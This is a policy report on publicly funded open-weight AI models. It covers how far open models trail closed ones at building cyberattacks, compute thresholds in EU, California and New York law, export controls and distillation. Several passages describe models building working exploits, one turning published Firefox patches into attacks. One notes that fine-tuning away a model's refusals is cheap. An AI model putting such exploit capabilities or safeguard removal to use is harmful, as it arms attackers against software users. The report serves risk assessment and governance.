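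The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The top American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which runs the attacker's own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

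Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had done so in six or seven.

The two institutes call these results preliminary and do not convert them into months. Kimi K3's overall score for hacking came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, such as filters that block harmful requests, so the comparison shows what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. Even so, a funded model with strengths like Kimi K3's could be the best open-weight model at everyday coding without making the most serious hacking abilities available any sooner.

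CAISI (2026) had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same model as in AISI's study, in April and found that it trailed the frontier by about eight months. This estimate covers five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gives them equal weight and combines the results using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

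p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

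### Why the estimates differ

| Open model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
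| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In the results DeepSeek reported, V4 looked nearly as good as the best American models. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and included some private ones that developers could not easily prepare for. V4 came close to the top models in competition mathematics but solved only 46 per cent of a set of abstract puzzles, against 79 per cent for GPT-5.5.

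The two institutes agree more closely when they measure similar things. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, as AISI did on its narrow tasks. But GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it trailed the frontier by about four months in hacking and six overall. Kimi K3's general scores, by contrast, were closer to the frontier than its hacking scores. A single average can hide these differences, so a funder needs to know the lag for the specific ability it is worried about.

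Distillation may explain some of the unevenness. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder says the Kimi K3 results support such accusations. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, a model trained on its outputs will learn little about hacking from them. This is plausible, but the weak hacking scores could also mean that Moonshot put less effort into training for hacking.

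An open model's lag is also shortest on the day it comes out, and it grows until a better open model is released. If a model trails by five months at release and no better open model appears for three months, the lag grows to eight months. Comparing release dates therefore gives a shorter lag than using the matching closed model's current age.

### Measurements since August

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and several organisations have since tested its hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 ranks first among open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index is shorter, at four months.

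Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on its own. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced this ability in Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. That gap is compatible with Epoch AI's longer estimate if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability but is less reliable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells competing closed models, but other evidence also points to a large advance. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

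Closed models have also improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Moonshot's newer open model matched an American closed model within 93 days on one index of general ability. On another, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

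These results make a six-month lag a reasonable assumption for hacking, but the best open model at hacking keeps changing. GLM-5.2 led in June, Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first in September. Suppose a laboratory wins a grant when the best open model is six months behind the closed frontier, and takes a year to match that model. Its own model will then be about 18 months behind the frontier. Unless other open developers have stopped releasing models, it will not make any hacking capability openly available sooner.

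### The adaptation buffer

The time before an ability becomes freely available is useful only if people use it to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences. AISI likewise describes the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare.

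Toner's argument starts from the access effect, the falling cost of any fixed ability. A task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep an ability away from criminals forever would have to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that control becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and urges governments to reduce the harm that a given spread of AI would cause.

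For hacking, Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and other vital services to improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from an attack. For biology, she suggests measures including monitoring for disease and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures do not need AI.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release, or researchers can get better at predicting which abilities are coming. In a simple version,

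buffer = W + L

where W is the months of warning before a closed model has the ability and L is the further months before an open model matches it. With two months' warning and a six-month lag, defenders have eight months. A grant that cuts the lag to four months leaves them with six, and they would need two more months of warning to make up the loss.

The harm from losing two months depends on how long the defenders need:

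| Time defenders need | Unprotected time with an 8-month buffer | Unprotected time with a 6-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | None | None |
| 9 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 18 months |

The grant increases exposure by the largest proportion when defenders would otherwise have almost finished. It adds no exposure if they work quickly. If they need years, most of the exposure would happen anyway, although two extra months could still do serious harm.

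Evidence suggests that defenders can use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users have the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the repairs to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of compute each. A longer buffer would help most if software companies used it to deliver repairs faster.

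Toner opposes strict, permanent controls, but she values the present delay between closed models and their open equivalents. A subsidy shortens that delay only if it supports a model that would lead the open field, and public compute given to defenders could help them finish their work sooner. Toner doubts that the delay will always be long enough, because AI may advance too fast or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, not the danger that humans lose control of AI systems.

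### What present grants could build

Grants of the present size are unlikely to produce the leading open-weight general model. OMAI's five-year budget is smaller than Denain and Wu's estimate of Z.ai's spending on research compute alone. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and that investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, so it can raise far more than OMAI's budget. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as OMAI's 8-billion-parameter model for images and video, although parameter counts are only a rough guide to cost.

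Having the most compute does not guarantee the lead. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But Chinese companies still make many of the best open models, partly because the American companies with the most compute keep their best models closed. Even Amazon, which has one of the world's largest cloud businesses, did not clearly overtake Kimi K3.1 Pro.

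Larger programmes, such as those Lambert and Hedlin propose, would have a better chance. If either plan worked as intended, the funded model might also be the first open model with some dangerous ability.

A small grant could still add capability if it paid a laboratory to specialise an existing open-weight model, as VibeThinker's developers did cheaply. A $100,000 grant to make such a model better at finding software flaws could make that ability available earlier than a $100 million grant for a general model that never outperforms other open models.

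## Compute thresholds and the size of a public grant

The main laws on advanced AI use training compute to determine which models they regulate. The European Union's most important threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶. A funder knows how many chips it is lending and for how long, so it can estimate before a project starts whether the model will be subject to legal duties.

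### From chips to operations

The estimate needs four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a government lends a laboratory 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At its peak, an H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A reasonable guess for utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, is 40 per cent, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other.

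10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run takes 21.6 million chip-hours. It passes 10²⁵ operations on its 30th day, and the same cluster would pass 10²⁶ on the 293rd day.

Buyers were paying about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 90-day run would cost about $59 million at the first price and $76 million at the second. Rents also change quickly. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, but by late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a glut. A government that fixes a grant in dollars therefore cannot be sure whether it will buy enough compute to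 cross a threshold. For example, $20 million buys just over 10²⁵ FLOP at $2.74 an hour, but about 8 × 10²⁴ at $3.53.

India's award to Sarvam is a real example using the same type of chip. Its 4,096 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, and that chip time would be worth about $49 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. But a developer also needs compute for experiments. If Sarvam's final training run took the same share of research compute that Denain and Wu found at three other companies, it would use between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the European threshold.

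The table applies the same calculation to other public support, as if every chip were an H100 and the whole award went into one model.

| Award | Chip-hours | Most FLOP in one model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories, top of the middle tier | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² |
| Large AI Grand Challenge, a quarter share | 2 million | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| OpenEuroLLM | 10 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Sarvam | 18 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
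| OMAI's whole budget, at $2.74 an hour | 55 million | 7.9 × 10²⁵ |

None of these awards could take a model past 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. Newer chips do more work per hour, so chip-hours alone can be a misleading measure of compute. Mistral's 5.8 million chip-hours for Large 4 would be about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s, but 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on chips twice as fast.

### The European presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert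 from its scientific panel.

Article 51 makes no exception for small or non-profit developers. At the October price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million, so a medium-sized public grant could bring a university spin-off under the same rules as Google. The rules would also cover an American developer that put such a model on the European market.

A lower threshold, at 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models. Above it, developers normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe an exemption from these two duties for models under a free and open-source licence. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A licence that forbids commercial use probably doesn't qualify, so a winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge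 could have met the terms of its award without qualifying for the exemption.

The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers of open-source models must then notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. They can follow an approved code of practice or show compliance in another way. European law is therefore more lenient with open developers only while their models are fairly small, and a programme on the scale Lambert wants would take their models beyond that size.

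The threshold could change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, every award in the table would fall below it.

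### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Running 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost about $192 million at the October price.

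According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set this figure at $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among several changes made in response to opponents, along with the removal of mandatory independent audits. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

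New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

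A large developer in New York must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Before or when it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Even the smaller developer's duties may be hard to enforce, because the clause on civil penalties of up to $3 million mentions only large developers.

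Neither state exempts open-weight models. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying", which covers publishing the weights. But the revenue test leaves a gap like the one in Anthropic's proposed framework. A nonprofit with little revenue could use public compute to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, publish the weights, and meet its transparency duty without reporting any tests for dangerous abilities.

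New York also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that runs a public computing centre for research, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The exemption does not mention companies that might train models on the consortium's machines. The law also leaves unclear whether a university that publishes a frontier model for everyone to use is still doing "academic research".

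| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵, as a presumption | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| H100 time to reach it | 7 million hours, $19 million | 70 million hours, $192 million | 70 million hours, $192 million |
| Small or non-profit developer above the line | All the systemic-risk duties | Basic duties only | Basic duties only, with an exemption for academic research |
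| Effect of open release | Waives documentation duties below the line, nothing above it | None | None |
| Can officials bring in a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |

### When somebody else fine-tunes the model

A person who modifies an open-weight model rarely takes on the original developer's duties. Under the EU guidelines, someone who changes a model significantly becomes a provider, and a change usually counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). For the 90-day model, a third is about 10²⁵ FLOP, or $20 million of chip time. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $6.4 million.

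Harmful changes cost far less. Fine-tuning typically needs under 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the 90-day model, 1 per cent would cost about $600,000, and removing a model's refusals can cost much less than that. The rule makes sense for documentation, since a hobbyist shouldn't have to describe how somebody else trained a model. But it also means that no one has a provider's safety duties for most modified copies.

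New York's law has a similar effect. It counts the compute used for fine-tuning together with the compute used to train the original model, so even a small change to a model above 10²⁶ operations would produce another frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so on the most natural reading, someone who spends $500 fine-tuning a downloaded model isn't a frontier developer.

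The original developer still has duties for its own model. If a modified copy contributed to a disaster, a New York developer might have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning about it. In a lawsuit, a large developer could argue that the person who modified the model was responsible. A funder that wants the developer to do more would have to ask before release, for example by requiring tests of how the model behaves after cheap fine-tuning.

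### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute became the usual basis for thresholds because it predicts, on average, how capable a model will be, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains, and because regulators can monitor chips. Because compute is also known in advance, a regulator can require a developer to prepare for safety tests before training starts, whereas a threshold based on dangerous abilities can't be applied until there is a model to test. A public funder can see how much compute a developer uses from its own machines' records, with almost no extra work.

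According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Both conditions are getting harder to meet.

Steady improvement in algorithms makes a fixed compute threshold less protective, because the same ability takes less compute to reach. Pilz and colleagues reported that the compute needed for one image task halved every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years, though algorithms for language models may improve faster or slower. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

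Distillation uses a small training run to transfer capabilities from a model trained with more compute. The EU guidelines therefore count the original model's compute when classifying a distilled version. The first text of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, but the amended law has no such clause. At the October price, $5 million buys about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a student model trained for that amount now falls far below New York's compute threshold, however capable its teacher was.

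Both states count post-training compute, but specialising a published model, as VibeThinker's developers did, can make it much more capable while adding little to the compute total.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. In its example, an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or tries many times. On H100s, the smaller training run would cost about $2 million instead of $192 million, but users would pay more for each answer.

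Repeated attempts matter most for tasks where the user can check the result, such as breaking into a program. If a model finds a working attack in 2 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With an open-weight model, users supply the compute for these attempts, so a limit on the developer's grant does not restrict how many they can make.

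Distributed training weakens the first condition because a developer could spread one run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* discusses several responses, including limiting the memory of such clusters and having internet providers help spot suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might evade the providers. A public funder can see what happens on its own machines, but it may not know what the same developer is doing elsewhere. OpenEuroLLM's award, for instance, covers four supercomputers.

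Compute can also make a harmless model look dangerous. A developer might spend 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that translates well between hundreds of languages but is poor at biology and hacking. In Europe, the developer could contest the presumption, though this takes some legal work. The opposite error, missing a dangerous small model, is harder to correct in California and New York, where officials cannot add such a model to the list. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller systems may pose risks and recommended that future laws consider more than compute, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes.

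These weaknesses are a strong reason not to use compute to declare a model safe, but a much weaker reason not to use it to choose which models to test first. A large run is still more likely than a small one to produce new abilities, and a needless test costs little compared with the run.

### Rules a funder could use instead

A funder could refuse to pay for any training run above a set amount of compute. This cap costs almost nothing to enforce and takes effect before the money is spent. But it would rule out the large general models that Lambert and Hedlin want, while allowing a specialised model for hacking or biology that needs little compute. The funder would also need to count the compute used to train any existing model that a developer started from, and that figure is often secret.

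The alternative to a compute threshold is a capability threshold, which sets the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. Testing against these thresholds measures what a funder cares about, but it takes money and skilled staff and can miss an ability. The developer has also used most of the compute by the time the results arrive.

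A funder can also apply the two rules in sequence, using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which can be published. In a hypothetical portfolio of 100 projects, ten are above the funder's compute line. Four projects would produce dangerous models, three of them above the line and one a small biology project. Each test costs $500,000 and catches three-quarters of dangerous models, with no false alarms.

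| Rule | Testing cost | Dangerous models published, on average | Harmless projects refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything above the line | None | 1 | 7 |
| Test every model | $50 million | 1 | 0 |
| Test models above the line | $5 million | 1.75 | 0 |
| Test models above the line and five small projects in biology and hacking | $7.5 million | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and real tests produce false alarms, which would block some harmless models. But the last row suggests that adding a second trigger, based on the subject of the research, is sensible. It catches the small project that a compute threshold misses and costs far less than testing everything. It fails if the danger comes from a small project in a field that nobody thought to list.

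Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. A funder can respond faster than a legislature because it can lower the threshold or add a subject in its next round of grants. The Commission has to adopt a formal amendment to change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology can only review the definitions each year and recommend changes. A funder could also count what the American laws leave out, such as the compute behind a teacher model, and require developers to declare any other machines they use for the same project.

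## Export controls when the weights are free to download

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but it also supports open-weight models that anyone in China can download. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended both encouraging open models and enforcing chip controls more strictly. The two policies conflict if developers use public compute to train an open-weight model that a Chinese laboratory could not have trained on its own chips, because the laboratory can then download it.

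### Chips for sale and chips for rent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term aim as limiting the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier models.

The controls have sometimes been loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and began to consider applications case by case. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that an independent American laboratory test the chips and that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the number shipped to American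 users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned, and a government memo reaffirmed the ban in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required anyone exporting advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

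The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold for systemic risk.

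The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, and existing data centres above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies. A Brazilian university that wants to train an open model on its own Nvidia cluster may therefore have to wait for a licence, although it can download published American models freely.

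### The law on weights

American export rules generally exclude published technology and software. Material counts as published once anyone can get it, for example from an open website, and pass it on without restriction. Without this exclusion, posting a model's weights could be an export, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally treats offering software for download abroad as an export.

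Just before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the weights of certain advanced closed models through its AI Diffusion Rule, which also included a worldwide licensing system for chips. Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the cutoff for models as 10²⁶ training operations. BIS also told American cloud companies to watch for foreign companies that might use an American subsidiary to have an advanced model trained and then take the weights. But the control did not cover published weights, so a laboratory that might have needed a licence to send its model to one foreign customer could have published the same model without one.

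The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before some of its requirements were due to take effect. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS officials were told not to enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the entry for model weights.

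Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, both of which are closed. The order led to the 18-day worldwide shutdown that R Street described. Some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of AI. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns.

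The order went further than BIS's traditional position that foreigners could use software on an American server as long as they could not download it or receive any code. The order was enforceable because Anthropic ran the service. If the weights had been public, people abroad could have kept using their own copies.

The table shows how these rules apply to a Chinese company.

| What the company wants | Position under US export rules since November 2026 |
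|---|---|
| To buy Blackwell chips | Banned |
| To buy H200 chips | Case-by-case licence, with conditions |
| To rent the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s abroad | Licence needed for the chips |
| To receive a private copy of a closed model's weights | No specific entry for weights, but restrictions on certain recipients still apply |
| To use a closed American model online | Traditionally outside the rules, but the government restricted two models in June 2026 |
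| To download published weights | Outside the rules |

A public funder could keep some legal control by requiring gated downloads, in which the developer checks each recipient. Those weights would probably not count as published, so export restrictions on particular countries and companies could still apply. Z.ai, for instance, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies cannot freely export to it. An American developer would probably need a licence to give Z.ai a gated model, but Z.ai could download an openly published one like anyone else.

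### What a rival gains from free weights

Supporters of chip controls often argue that compute decides who leads in AI. On this view, giving away a model does little harm, because a rival without enough chips cannot train the next one or serve many customers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls for stronger chip controls as the most durable way to keep America's lead.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). With a release every six months, its best model is three months old on average, and with a release every year, it would be six months old. Moonshot would therefore be a further three months behind on average, even if each new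 model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay the model until early 2027 or later. These are anonymous accounts of what might happen, and the rule had been in force for only a week, but they suggest that Chinese laboratories cannot easily replace the chips they rent abroad.

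Z.ai's plans also suggest that free weights are a poor substitute for training a model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, had been free to download since July, yet Z.ai wanted to train a model of similar size. It may have wanted a different design, or a model it could sell without depending on a competitor. It would have had little reason to spend so much scarce compute if downloading Kimi K3 had met its needs.

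The opposing view is that free weights save a rival the cost of training and give it a base to improve. The hypothetical American grant of 10,000 H100s for 90 days would provide 21.6 million chip-hours. A Chinese laboratory with only 760 H100s would need more than three years to repeat a training run that used them all. If the American developer publishes the weights, the laboratory can download them at once. Fine-tuning the model with 1 per cent of the original compute would take it about 12 days.

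AI laboratories build on other companies' weights. In early 2025, a Chinese company was already using American ones: DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training Meta's Llama models, as well as Alibaba's Qwen models, on R1's outputs. Sharing also helps American companies. Just Security reports that Cursor and Windsurf, two major US coding platforms, have integrated models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Since most new derivatives are now built on Chinese models, Americans may gain more from Chinese weights than Chinese developers gain from American ones.

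Z.ai also showed how much a laboratory can gain by improving an existing base model. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The claim may be exaggerated, but the approach would suit any laboratory that has a good base model and too few chips to train a larger one. A laboratory without a base model of its own could start from a publicly funded American model.

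Published methods could help a Chinese laboratory even more than published weights. Suppose export controls halve its compute, and an American project publishes a technique that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The laboratory can then still train an equally capable model. American companies can use the technique too, so they may keep their lead, but the controls no longer prevent the Chinese laboratory from reaching that level. This matters most for fully open projects such as OMAI.

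Both views are partly right. Chips strongly affect who can train the best model and how many people can use it, while free weights have more effect on what someone with few chips can do, such as fine-tuning a model to find software flaws. An American open model currently gives Chinese laboratories little if it is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which they can already use.

A publicly funded model that trails the closed frontier by eight months does not make any ability freely available sooner while other open models trail by six. If chip controls slowed Chinese developers enough to increase their lag to ten months, the funded model would arrive two months before any other open model of the same ability. The more effective the controls are, the more a subsidised American release could add to what rivals and criminals can get. Other American companies may fill the gap first, as Amazon did with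 Ergo, but a funder should not assume that today's supply of Chinese models will continue.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities without its weights. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation and changed how it gained access to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, in breach of export rules. Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation, which he considers fair, from the covert theft of American technology.

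The evidence about Kimi K3 is incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports strong suspicions of industrial-scale distillation, but no evidence that Mythos was used to train the model. Kratsios's claim was about Fable, so this does not settle it. The legal status of some past rentals is also uncertain, since Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's recent statements about them "contestable".

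There is better evidence that distillation has helped Z.ai. One person quoted by The Business Times said GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. If that is right, closed companies can slow a competitor by controlling access to their models. The delay would be harder to explain if distillation contributed little.

Open-weight developers cannot use these safeguards, because anyone who has a model's weights can generate as many answers as their own computers allow. They can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and a student model can learn more from these probabilities than from the finished text. Anyone can therefore use a publicly funded open-weight model for free, either to train it further or to train another model on its outputs.

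This is a problem for Hedlin's suggestion that closed laboratories sell open ones the right to distil their models. The arrangement would produce better American open models, but Chinese laboratories could then distil those. The closed company would indirectly give away some of the ability that its safeguards were meant to protect. It could reduce the loss by licensing only an older model or by leaving out dangerous subjects, though either would make the open model less useful to some researchers.

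Congress has considered penalties for improper distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed what became the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, H.R. 8283. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes an April draft that would direct the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly query and copy American models. The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or sanctioning them under a 1977 law on presidential emergency powers.

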